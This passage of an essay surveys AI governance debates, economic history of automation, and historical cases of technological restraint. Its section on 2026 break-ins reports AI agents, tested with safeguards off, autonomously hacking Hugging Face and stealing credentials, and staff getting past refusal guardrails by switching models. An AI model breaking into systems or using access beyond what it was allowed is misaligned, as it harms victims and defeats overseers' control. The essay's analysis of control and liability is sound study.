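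The draft would also make the halt hard to end. The council can act only by consensus, so either the United States or China could veto any permanent loosening of the rules while both stayed in the agreement. A country that feared falling behind once the race resumed would have a reason to use that veto even after scientists had solved the safety problem.

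## The view that institutions decide what AI does to society

MIRI's draft would control chips, training runs and research, all of which come before anyone uses a model. Others think the choices that matter most come afterwards, when companies decide what to build with a model, employers decide whose jobs it changes, and courts decide who pays when it does harm. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend one version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson defend another in *Power and Progress* (2023), a book about who gains when machines make work more productive.

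Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology in the sense that electricity is one, and they think it could eventually redefine most jobs. But they reject technological determinism, and they expect the change to take decades, which would give people many chances to influence it.

### Four stages with separate speed limits

Much of their argument depends on separating four stages that people often lump together as "AI progress". Narayanan illustrates the stages with programming in slides for a World Bank conference.

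| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Researchers invent large language models | Hardware, cost and a habit of crowding around popular ideas |
| Applications | A company builds a code editor around a model | Costly errors, and know-how that nobody has written down |
| Adoption | Individuals use the editor to make simple apps | The time people need to learn a tool and change their habits |
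| Diffusion | Highly personalised software becomes common | Firms, laws and social norms that have to change too |

Self-driving cars illustrate the second limit. AlphaZero could learn chess in hours by playing against itself because losing a game harmed no one. Cars also improve by driving, collecting data and driving again, but a mistake can kill someone, so developers had to expand testing gradually, over more than two decades.

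Electricity did little to raise measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners saw large gains only after they rebuilt their factories around production lines and reorganised the work.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust headline figures for AI use. They cite a study that found 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. The study estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125–0.875 percentage points, which would mean that people were about 25% more productive in the hours when they used AI.

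*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both the slow diffusion and the speed limits. It comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly becomes superintelligent. One reason for doubt is that people had to work out how to reorganise factories around electricity, whereas a sufficiently capable AI might do that kind of work itself. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that most of the limits lie outside the AI system. A better model can't pass a law or make a hospital trust it. In a footnote they admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if anyone achieves recursive self-improvement. That footnote matters more than it did in 2025, since Amodei says AI now helps to build its successors at several companies.

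### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor use "nonproliferation" for policies that limit how many people can obtain powerful AI, such as licences for developers or bans on models that anyone can download. They prefer resilience, which means improving society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source.

Their example is phishing, in which a criminal tricks an employee into giving away a password. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for a sales campaign or a fraud. The better defences are email filters, browser warnings and staff training, which also work against human criminals. For biological weapons, they would screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials. Many of these measures would fit easily into Buterin's programme.

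*Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (2026) compares AI with nuclear weapons. Inspectors can monitor enriched uranium, which is hard to make and hard to do without. The paper argues that AI has no equivalent, and that models anyone can download are only months behind the best private ones. A government that tried to keep dangerous capabilities scarce would therefore need ever more control over what people could build and publish. The paper also notes that the US government once restricted the export of encryption software because criminals might use it. After courts and officials relaxed those rules, encryption became the basis of online banking.

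Scher and colleagues would object that advanced chips are a physical bottleneck, but even they don't expect chip controls to last without limits on research. The two sides agree to a surprising extent about what lasting nonproliferation would require, but disagree about whether the danger justifies those measures.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't think anyone can settle that by multiplying probabilities. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, but nobody has a similar record for AI catastrophes, and forecasters' guesses often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that help whichever view of AI is right, such as protecting whistleblowers and funding research on risks. They accept that a few of their own proposals don't meet this standard. Releasing models openly, for example, would spread power and help defenders, but it could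 make a superintelligence harder to control.

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that resilience also needs legislation, money and cooperation among many government agencies, and that the American federal government is bad at all of this. As of May 2026, they had seen no concrete federal action even on transparency and auditing, which people on both sides support. A plan that relies on institutions could fail just because they don't do what it requires.

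### Who gets the gains

Acemoglu and Johnson worry more about who benefits from change than about how fast it happens. They argue against what they call the "productivity bandwagon", the belief that better machines automatically raise wages.

The belief confuses average productivity with marginal productivity, the output one more worker adds. Suppose 100 people make 1,000 shirts a day, and a new machine lets ten people make the same number. Average output rises from ten shirts per worker to 100. But if the machine needs only ten operators, an eleventh adds nothing, so the owner has no reason to compete for workers by raising pay. If cheaper shirts sell so well that the owner opens new factories, or if the technology creates new jobs in design and repair, employers do have to compete for workers.

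Even then, Acemoglu and Johnson argue, workers get a good share only if they have enough power to claim it. Unions, voting rights and labour laws can give them that power.

British industrialisation is one of their main cases. The economic historian Robert Allen, in a 2009 article called *Engels' Pause*, put the figures together:

| Period | Growth in output per worker | Growth in real wages |
|---|---|---|
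| 1780–1840 | 46% | 12% |
| 1840–1900 | 90% | 123% |

Relative to output per worker, wages fell by about 23% in the first period (1.12 ÷ 1.46 = 0.77) and by 1900 had recovered to about 90% of their original level. Sixty years was longer than most people's working lives, so many of those who lived through the early factories never saw the recovery. Some workers did far worse than the average. Handloom weavers' earnings fell by more than half in the first three decades of the nineteenth century.

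During the first period, workers had little power. Parliament banned unions from 1799 to 1824, and courts could jail a worker who left before his contract ended. Acemoglu and Johnson attribute the later gains to the new kinds of work that railways and engineering created and to workers organising. Parliament limited working hours in textile factories in 1847, gave many urban working men the vote in 1867 and gave unions firmer legal protection in 1871.

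Wages began to catch up well before most working men could vote, which is a problem for the argument about power. To explain the same figures, Allen argues that new machines made capital scarce and profitable, owners reinvested their profits, and wages rose once there was enough capital for each worker. Other historians, notably Gregory Clark, think real wages started to rise earlier than these figures suggest. So the British case shows that wages can lag far behind productivity for two generations, but it doesn't settle how much of the recovery in wages depended on workers forcing it.

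The remedy for AI depends partly on that question. If Allen's mechanism is the main one, wages may catch up as investment grows, provided that people are still needed for some work. Rather than wait, Acemoglu and Johnson would cut taxes on labour, which in the United States are higher than taxes on equipment, and support technologies that help workers do new things. Mechanize's founders think AI that replaces people will prevail because it is more productive. Acemoglu and Johnson would answer that tax law and bargaining power help determine what is profitable.

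### Taking phones out of classrooms

Societies can also restrict a technology after nearly everyone has it. By the early 2020s, most teenagers in rich countries owned a smartphone and took it to school. UNESCO, the UN's education agency, counted 60 education systems with national bans on phones in schools at the end of 2023. A year later it counted 79, about 40% of those it tracks.

Pupils often ignored the rules. In the OECD's 2022 PISA survey of 15-year-olds, 29% of students at schools that banned smartphones said they still used one there several times a day.

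Studies of school phone bans have produced different results. In *Ill Communication*, Beland and Murphy (2016) studied 91 English schools that introduced bans at different times. Test scores rose by about 6% of a standard deviation, a small gain, and by about twice as much among the weakest pupils. When Kessel and colleagues repeated the analysis in Sweden in 2020, they found no effect. In Florida, Figlio and Özek (2025) found that suspensions rose in the first year of a ban, especially among Black students, and then began to fall. In the second year, test scores improved and students had fewer unexcused absences.

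Goodyear and colleagues (2025) compared 30 English schools, some with strict phone rules and some with permissive ones. Pupils at the strict schools spent about 40 minutes less on their phones during the school day, but not significantly less over the whole day, and their mental wellbeing was no better. The study collected data at only one point in time, so other differences between the schools may have affected the results.

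The bans changed where and when children used phones far more than they changed how much children used them overall. They were also unusually easy to introduce. A head teacher already has authority over the building, and a school that bans phones doesn't fall behind in test scores against a rival that allows them, whereas an employer that gives up a profitable AI system may well lose business. Partial compliance is enough to make a classroom quieter, but not to prevent a disaster that one user could cause.

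### Slow customers and fast agents

American firms have adopted AI gradually. On one question in the US Census Bureau's business survey, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures published by August 2026. At that rate, half a percentage point a month, it would take nearly five more years to reach half of all firms, though it could happen sooner because adoption often speeds up in the middle. The question also counts a company that uses AI once a fortnight the same as one that has rebuilt its business around AI. Still, these figures look more like the slow spread of electricity than a sudden transformation.

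The break-ins of 2026 were much harder to reconcile with the theory, because the AI agents could do harm without any firm reorganising its work or any customer adopting anything. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI system had broken into its infrastructure and, as Axios reported, stolen cloud credentials. Five days later, OpenAI said the attackers were its own models, which it had been testing on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability. One of them had not yet been released, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’* (2026). Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests.

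Some experts thought people were making too much of the Hugging Face attack. The Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun told Hindustan Times that it was mainly a public relations story, because OpenAI attracts investors by describing its technology as dangerous. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the AI industry, points out in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* (2026) that OpenAI had switched off safeguards that might have stopped the agents, but he calls the attack a wake-up call. OpenAI may have had a motive to dramatise the break-in, but Hugging Face, the victim, had reported it first.

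Hugging Face's response partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. The company used AI to detect the intrusion and reconstruct it. But when its staff asked leading models to help analyse the attack, safety guardrails meant to stop attackers blocked the work, so the staff turned to GLM, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Hugging Face also made itself more resilient in a very ordinary way, by improving its alarms so that a serious warning would reach someone within minutes on any day of the week.

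Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that AI's benefits and risks come mainly from deployment, so the speed of progress in AI methods was "not directly relevant". They also expected companies to keep AI under control because badly controlled AI makes poor business sense. In May 2026 they noted that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, but they were writing about human criminals.

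They replied to the break-ins in September, in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (2026). They concede that they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in a single field such as hacking. They still regard the break-ins mainly as a security failure. They argue that known methods of control (restrictions outside the model, such as limits on its access) would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI didn't use them. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and more research on control, because today's methods won't contain more capable agents.

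Liability follows from Narayanan and Kapoor's original theory. In 2025 they argued that companies neglect safety when the harm falls on other people, and stop neglecting it once regulation makes them pay. In this case OpenAI ran the test and Hugging Face suffered the break-in. But a rule on testing has to cover a developer's internal work before it releases anything, and Narayanan and Kapoor now propose standards for how AI companies run themselves, to "pace the frontier". That brings them much closer to Amodei than their preference for regulating AI's uses once suggested.

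Narayanan and Kapoor also think the incidents support their prediction that trouble will build gradually. The agents were bad at hiding their tracks, and their behaviour became public while they were still far from causing serious harm. This is reassuring about those agents but weaker evidence about more capable ones, because people can only count the break-ins they detect. Narayanan and Kapoor treat the companies' response as a test of their framework. The public reacted fiercely and OpenAI paused some of its training, but in September the two still considered it an open question whether companies would change how they work.

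## Whether wanted technologies have been held back before

Both sides of the argument over slowing AI appeal to history. Mechanize's founders think no society can forgo a technology that quickly gives its users an overwhelming advantage, while Grace points to many valuable technologies that people have held back. Examples alone won't settle the disagreement, because history has plenty for either side. The more important questions are how each side finds its cases and what it counts as holding a technology back.

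### Two collections of cases

Matthijs Maas has the largest collection of candidate cases of technological restraint, with about 160. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), he describes restraint as a decision to hold off indefinitely on developing a technology, or at least on deploying it. He has rated each case, by his own judgement, for how strong the restraint was and how well it would transfer to advanced AI. He warns that many of the cases still need much more analysis.

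Some of his cases involve a clear decision. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned "death dust", a radiological weapon. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and nobody built it. Other cases fit his definition badly. Weavers went without the flying shuttle for some five thousand years, until 1733, apparently because nobody had thought of it. Investors in England ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. These delays count against the idea that inventions arrive on a fixed schedule, but they don't show that people can stop a technology on purpose.

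Maas also includes early electric cars, which he says lost out because buyers found petrol cars more masculine and wanted to go touring. A simpler explanation is that the batteries of the time stored too little energy for long trips, so customers chose the better product.

AI Impacts, the research group Grace co-founded, uses a narrower definition. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have expected substantial value from a technology but didn't pursue it because of concerns about harms that would not directly affect them. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and searching the literature, then choose promising ones to study. The group's *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases it has investigated and eleven "plausible" ones it hasn't.

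The most striking of the three cases is geoengineering, which here means spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that this would cost $1–10 billion a year and be worth $1–10 trillion a year to the world by mid-century, but opposition from climate scientists and environmental groups has blocked even most research on it. The second case is nuclear power, which several countries have banned or regulated so heavily that few companies build it. The third is the human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine faster. Nobody ran one for a COVID-19 vaccine until regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route.

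Rick Korzekwa, who drew lessons from these cases in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, thinks the main reason for doubt is that it's unclear who would have received the value. A country that cools the planet pays the full cost but shares the benefit with every other country. A vaccine maker that finishes two months early may save many lives without selling many more doses. The value that any one actor gave up may therefore have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion. AI companies can charge customers for what they build, so the forces that stopped geoengineering might be too weak to stop them.

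Korzekwa also explains how regulators can hold back a valuable technology for decades. They take the blame if they approve it and it goes wrong, but get little credit if it goes well. The restrictions can then reinforce themselves. As American utilities built fewer nuclear plants, they had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply, and the high price discouraged later buyers.

His colleague Jeffrey Heninger takes this further in AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*. American companies did not start any nuclear reactor between 1978 and 2013 that they later finished, and countries that still build reactors use designs from before 1970. Heninger argues that innovation in most industries happens in a few cities, and that when regulation crushes one of these clusters, the work usually doesn't just move abroad. If he is right, it is less certain than it sounds that someone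 else will build a technology that one country gives up. But other countries could burn coal and gas, so they had little reason to take over the nuclear research America had given up.

### Recombinant DNA

In June 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in the biochemist Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The instructor was alarmed that a cancer-causing gene might spread through the population and contacted Berg. Mertz dropped the plan (Yi, 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*). But within two years her fellow student John Morrow, working with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had cloned animal genes in bacteria.

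On 26 July 1974, Berg and other leading biologists published a letter asking scientists everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. Many scientists protested, but the moratorium was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

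About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 and agreed that most recombinant DNA research should resume under safeguards. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* sets out stricter containment for riskier experiments. A few experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes, had to wait. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the recommendations into guidelines in July 1976 and relaxed them in the following years as the dangers turned out to be small.

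Most of the scientists had therefore given up two kinds of experiment for seven months. The NIH funded the vast majority of the research and could withhold money from anyone who broke its guidelines. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, attributes the success to scientists raising the alarm themselves and acting before an entrenched opposition could form. He doubts that the same approach would work on later controversies, partly because economic self-interest had become much stronger.

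Commercial interests had already arrived during the moratorium. Stanford applied for a patent on gene cloning in November 1974 on behalf of Cohen and Boyer, who had both signed the letter. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. In early 1977, during a race to clone the insulin gene, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. According to Yi, the scientists learned of the breach on 4 February and kept working with the clones before eventually destroying them. The researcher seems to have made an honest mistake at first, but the decision to carry on is hard to explain without the race.

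### Biological weapons

The United States announced the end of its offensive biological weapons programme on 25 November 1969 and destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972. Leitenberg writes in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the Soviet Union at first opposed a separate treaty on these weapons but changed its position in 1971. The two countries then negotiated the final text of the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons. States began signing it in 1972, and it took effect in March 1975.

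Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, call the Biological Weapons Convention, which has 188 parties, a remarkable achievement. They know of no documented case since 1975 of one state attacking another with a biological agent. But the convention has no system for checking that its members comply.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention but expanded its own programme. In 1973 it set up Biopreparat, a civilian drug and vaccine company that served as a cover for weapons work, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Biopreparat*. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and factories in the programme. It was the largest biological weapons programme anyone has ever run, and it continued at least into the 1990s, according to the Federation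 of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how big the programme was only after senior scientists began to defect in 1989. Arms Control Today (2005) reported that the US government still accused Russia of running an offensive programme.

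The Americans may have made matters worse. A Soviet general who secretly worked for the FBI and CIA passed Moscow false reports that the United States had a hidden programme of its own. Soviet leaders stepped up their work around the same time, in January 1973. They might well have done so anyway, but the reports gave them a reason to think the Americans were cheating too.

The American decision to renounce biological weapons has lasted more than half a century, but it was a smaller sacrifice than it seems. The United States still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and biological weapons are unpredictable on a battlefield. Cheap weapons of mass destruction would also have helped weaker countries most, so a superpower had selfish reasons to want everyone to give them up.

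### Nuclear weapons

The first attempt to control nuclear weapons was the most ambitious. In 1946 the American Baruch Plan proposed giving an international body a monopoly on dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites Boudreaux and colleagues' lesson that rivals are unlikely to see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

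In March 1963, when four countries had the bomb, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 might have it in the 1970s. Nine have it now. Kennedy said he feared such a spread "unless we are successful" in preventing it, though people often present his warning as a forecast that restraint proved wrong. He was also campaigning for a treaty to limit nuclear tests, which gave him a reason to stress the danger. Nobody knows how many countries would have built the bomb without the diplomacy that followed, so the gap between 25 and nine is a poor measure of what diplomacy achieved.

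It is better to count national nuclear weapons programmes. *Paths Untaken* puts the number that states started or considered at roughly 31 to 38. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, so between 71% and 76% of those programmes left no lasting arsenal. South Africa went furthest before turning back, building six bombs and then dismantling them around 1990.

The countries that stopped had various reasons. West Germany had American protection, and South Korea and Taiwan gave up their programmes under American pressure. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 offered help with civilian nuclear power to countries that promised not to build weapons. Some programmes ended by force, as when Israeli jets destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. Those cases shouldn't count as restraint, and neither should cases where a country discussed a bomb for a few months and lost interest. So the share that showed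 restraint is lower than three quarters, though probably still large.

But this is the rate at which individual countries abstain, and the technology exists anyway. Suppose ten countries could each build some weapon, and each independently has a 75% chance of abstaining. The chance that all ten abstain is only about 6% (0.75¹⁰). Limiting the number of nuclear powers is still well worth doing, because every extra one adds some risk of war or theft. Limiting the number of countries with a technology would achieve much less if it could destroy the world the first time anyone built it.

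### Edited babies and supersonic airliners

By 2015 a cheap technique called CRISPR had made it fairly easy to edit the genes of a human embryo. A child born from that embryo would pass the changes on to later generations. Leading biologists called for a halt to this use of the technique, first in journals and then at an international conference. *Trust in Science*, a 2017 paper, compares these events with the ones that led to Asilomar.

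In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV. Their father had the virus, but clinics could already safely prevent a father from passing it on. Scientists in China and abroad condemned He almost at once. His experiments led to a third birth, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. China then made implanting edited embryos a crime. The organisers of an international summit in 2023 said that using the technique to make babies was still unacceptable, and by the end of 2025 nobody had publicly reported another case.

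The response to He Jiankui's experiment was impressive, but few people had much reason to repeat it. A couple at risk of passing on a genetic disease can nearly always have several embryos tested and choose a healthy one. Parents will be more tempted by editing if it can offer improvements that testing can't. In 2025 an American start-up called Preventive announced about $30 million in funding to study embryo editing, while professional societies in the field called for a ten-year moratorium. People also know about He Jiankui's experiment mainly because he wanted to publicise it, and a doctor who wanted to avoid prison would keep a similar experiment secret.

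Supersonic airliners disappeared mostly for financial reasons, although they are sometimes listed as an example of restraint. British Airways and Air France flew Concorde from 1976 to 2003. It burned far more fuel per passenger than an ordinary jet, and only 14 ever entered service. Politics also played a part. The US Congress stopped funding an American rival in 1971, and in 1973 regulators banned civil supersonic flight over land, which removed many routes that might have been profitable. In June 2025 President Trump ordered an end to the ban, so it may soon become clear how much it was holding companies back.

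### How frontier AI compares

| | Recombinant DNA | Biological weapons | Nuclear weapons | Germline editing | Supersonic airliners | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the incentive | Scientific, soon commercial | Modest for nuclear powers | Very strong for threatened states | Weak so far | Mostly prestige | Very strong, commercial and military |
| Capable actors | Many laboratories | Many states | Dozens of states | Many laboratories and clinics | A few manufacturers | A few companies, mostly American and Chinese |
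| Visibility of the work | High, in a small field that published | Very low | Fairly high | Low until a birth | Very high | High for large data centres, low for the work inside |
| Substitutes | Few, but the work could wait | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Protection by an ally | Embryo testing | Ordinary jets | Weaker AI for some uses |
| Delay or abandonment | Delay of seven months for most work | Abandonment by some, secret expansion by one | Abandonment by most states that considered them | Delay, with a known breach | Abandonment, perhaps temporary | Short delays at single companies |

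On the first row, frontier AI is closest to nuclear weapons, and the commercial incentive may make it even harder to hold back. A country had to spend heavily on a bomb for years before it got anything useful, whereas AI companies can sell each model while they develop the next. *Paths Untaken* lists features that seem to have helped past restraint, including a long development period with an uncertain result and nothing profitable along the way, public aversion, and control by a single institution. Maas thinks these three are all missing or weaker in AI.

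The small number of leading companies is the most encouraging entry in the table, because fewer people have to agree than in the nuclear case. Better algorithms could erode this advantage.

AI development could also become harder to monitor. A government can find a very large data centre, but Korzekwa points out that training an AI and updating a search engine may look much the same from outside. *The Closing Window* (2026), which proposes controls much like those in MIRI's draft, warns that they might not be enough once a catastrophically dangerous model existed. Inspectors would then have to watch even small clusters that could run it, which might be prohibitively difficult. Heninger similarly thinks that, for technology in general, it is much easier to prevent an invention than to stop others copying it.

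A close substitute made it easier to restrict CFCs, but frontier AI may not have one. Although weaker AI can replace it in some jobs, the most valuable uses may require the most capable models.

### Whether history gives a base rate

The base rate for restraint is the share of dangerous but wanted technologies that people held back. Neither collection can provide it, because both researchers looked for cases of restraint. Nobody has counted the technologies that people built, so Maas's 160 cases could be 16% of 1,000 dangerous but wanted technologies or 1.6% of 10,000.

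Some apparent cases of restraint may also be misclassified. A company that abandons an unprofitable project has good reason to say that it acted out of concern for the public, and historians may believe it. Agreements can also be counted as successes while they are being secretly violated. A list of successes compiled in 1978 would probably have included the Biological Weapons Convention without reservation, even though the Soviet organization Biopreparat was making biological weapons at the time. A list compiled today may contain similar mistakes.

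Maas argues that the opposite error, undercounting the technologies that people held back, is at least as likely. People remember the weapons that states built and the treaties that failed, while an idea that a committee rejected may appear only in a footnote. Suppose people seriously considered 100 dangerous technologies, built 80 and held back 20. If historians know about 80% of those that were built but only a quarter of the others, they will find 64 that went ahead and five that didn't. They would conclude that people hold back about 7%, when the true figure is 20%. The example shows that the bias could be large, but its numbers are invented, and no one knows the real ones.

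Maas also warns that people explain restraint away afterwards, for example by assuming that a weapon a government rejected would never have worked. This can make a theory like Mechanize's impossible to refute, as Drago complained. Believers in restraint can make the opposite mistake of treating every abandoned project as a moral choice. Minutes, budgets and letters from the time are the best protection against both mistakes, because they may show whether the people who stopped a project expected it to succeed.

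The best available rate is for nuclear programmes, because researchers have tried to list both those that succeeded and those that stopped. It supports the claim that most countries can give up even a very powerful weapon under the right mix of protection, pressure and treaties. It can't be used to estimate the chance that every capable company and country will give up advanced AI. That would require a rate for technologies that offered a huge advantage, had no good substitute and were within reach of several rivals. Among the cases here, only nuclear weapons come close, and the great powers built them. A single failure is very weak evidence about the odds, since it would be unsurprising even if such attempts had a 50% chance of success.

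Past pauses are better evidence for a short delay to AI than for a halt lasting decades. Heninger finds that most of the historical evidence for worldwide pauses concerns periods of about 50 years, and the recombinant DNA moratorium shows that scientists can stop within weeks of a public appeal, so it is unreasonable to dismiss a pause of months or years as unprecedented. But nearly all the long pauses Heninger describes involved technologies that brought little private profit or had a tolerable alternative, which makes them much weaker evidence that a halt on AI could last for decades.

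## Whether individuals change the course of events

The events that led to the recombinant DNA moratorium began when one worried instructor contacted Paul Berg about a student's planned experiment. It is hard to tell how much that instructor mattered, because several people may notice a danger independently, just as several inventors often arrive at the same invention. Anyone who hopes to change the course of AI by becoming, advising or replacing a powerful person faces the same uncertainty.

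Economists have got around part of the problem by studying cases where chance removed someone. Their results suggest that some people have far more influence than others, and that this depends heavily on a person's position and the institutions around it. In science and technology, individuals seem to affect when something happens more often than whether it happens at all.

### National leaders

Economic growth often changes when a country changes its leader, but this is weak evidence that leaders affect growth, since voters may have removed the old leader because of a recession. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, therefore looked only at leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents, because the timing of such deaths doesn't depend on the economy. They found 57 such deaths with enough data on growth, across 130 countries from 1945 to 2000.

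For each death, they compared average growth in the five years before with the five years after, leaving out the year of the death. Growth normally varies a lot, so they tested whether it changed more around these deaths than it usually did in the same countries. The variance of the changes was 31% higher than expected if leaders made no difference. Chance alone would produce a result that strong about 6% of the time on one of their tests and 2% on the other, so the evidence is good but not overwhelming. On average, growth neither rose nor fell, presumably because some leaders who died were better than their successors and others were worse.

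Jones and Olken estimate that a leader one standard deviation above the mean, better than about five in six, adds 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. An economy that grows at 3.5% a year instead of 2% is about 16% larger after ten years.

Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, reached nearly the same figure by another method. They took all leaders, not just those who died, and shuffled the order in which each country's leaders served. If leaders don't matter, their real terms should match the ups and downs of growth no better than the shuffled ones, but they matched better than 997 of 1,000 shuffles.

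| Countries | Jones and Olken: effect on annual growth | Berry and Fowler: effect on annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.5 points | 1.5 points |
| Autocracies | 2.1 points | About 2 points |
| Countries that changed system | Not separated | About 1.5 points |
| Democracies | None detected | None detected |

The obvious explanation for the last row is that parliaments, courts and elections limit what a leader can do. Among autocrats, Jones and Olken found the strongest effects in countries without political parties. Berry and Fowler suggest another possibility, that democracies choose leaders of similar quality, so replacing one with another changes little. The contrast between democracies and autocracies is also disputed, since Easterly and Pennings found that leaders accounted for at least as much variation in democracies as in autocracies.

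Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, also tried to identify which leaders mattered and found that few had made a statistically significant contribution to growth. Any single case might be a coincidence, even a seemingly clear one like China, whose economy grew by 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% afterwards. Economists can therefore be fairly confident that leaders matter without being able to say which ones did.

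Assassinations provide a second test. Political events may lead someone to attack a leader, but luck largely decides whether the attack kills the leader. In 1939, Hitler left a Munich beer hall early to catch a train because bad weather had stopped him from flying home. A bomb exploded there 13 minutes later and would probably have killed him if he had stayed. Jones and Olken (2009), in *Hit or Miss?*, compared attempts that killed a leader with attempts that failed. In their 2007 draft, they counted 298 attempts on national leaders since 1875, of which 59 succeeded. After the assassination of an autocrat, a country was 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy than after a failed attempt, and the difference lasted at least ten years. They found no such effect for democratic leaders. However, most attempts fail, and failed attempts may slightly reduce the chance of democracy,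 so attempts as a whole did little to bring it about.

The heads of companies may matter more to AI than presidents do, but there is evidence that individual chief executives make little difference. Berry and Fowler studied the chief executives of nearly 600 large American companies from 1970 onwards. They tested nine outcomes, including investment and return on assets, and found a significant effect on only one, the amount of cash a company held. This is a reason to doubt that replacing one AI executive with another would change much. But all nine outcomes were financial, and a chief executive who has little effect on profits could still have a large effect on how carefully the company tests its models.

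### Leading scientists

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin applied the same idea to research. They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, and used software that groups papers by topic to map the small fields each had worked in. They compared those fields with similar ones whose leading scientist had lived.

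After the scientist's death, former co-authors published about 21% fewer papers in the field, while everyone else published about 9% more. Co-authors had written only about 11% of the papers before. In a field with 100 papers a year, their output would fall from 11 papers to 8.7, while everyone else's would rise from 89 to 96.7. The total would rise slightly, to about 105, but the estimate of this overall increase is too imprecise to rely on.

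The new papers came mainly from people who had not worked in the field before. Outsiders wrote about 38% more papers that later ranked in the top 1% for citations. Azoulay and colleagues checked whether the eminent scientists had kept outsiders away by controlling grants or journals. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 scientists had sat on the main grant review committees, and another three had edited journals. Outsiders more likely stayed away because they did not want to challenge a famous expert on the expert's own subject.

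These scientists therefore had a much clearer effect on who worked on a problem and which ideas they brought to it than on how much research got done. The newcomers mostly worked on the field's existing questions and did not overturn its main findings. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields with a very different structure, such as particle physics, where a few huge teams share expensive equipment. Training the most capable AI models looks more like particle physics than like a small biology laboratory, so an outsider with a good idea may still need one of a few companies to try it.

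### Leo Szilard and the fission papers

People in AI safety have cited the physicist Leo Szilard as someone who foresaw a dangerous technology years ahead and acted to reduce the risk. MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduces a case study in which Katja Grace checked that story. Szilard had thought of a nuclear chain reaction by 1934. When he heard in January 1939 that German chemists had split uranium, he raised his fears with scientists at Columbia University, as Physics Today (1976) describes. He wanted physicists to stop publishing results that might help Germany build a bomb.

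Leo Szilard's first attempt to keep fission research secret failed. In March 1939 he and Edward Teller argued for holding back papers on the neutrons that fission releases, since those neutrons could keep a chain reaction going. Enrico Fermi disagreed but went along with the majority. Within days they learned that Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris had published similar results, and the Americans published theirs too.

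The second attempt at secrecy went better. In 1940 Fermi measured graphite's neutron absorption and found it low enough for use in a reactor. Szilard asked him to keep the figure secret, and Fermi agreed after George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, took Szilard's side. Other physicists then began to withhold papers. According to APS News (2024), the editor of *Physical Review* sent 18 of them for publication in March 1946. Two were about element 94, now called plutonium, which was used in the bomb dropped on Nagasaki.

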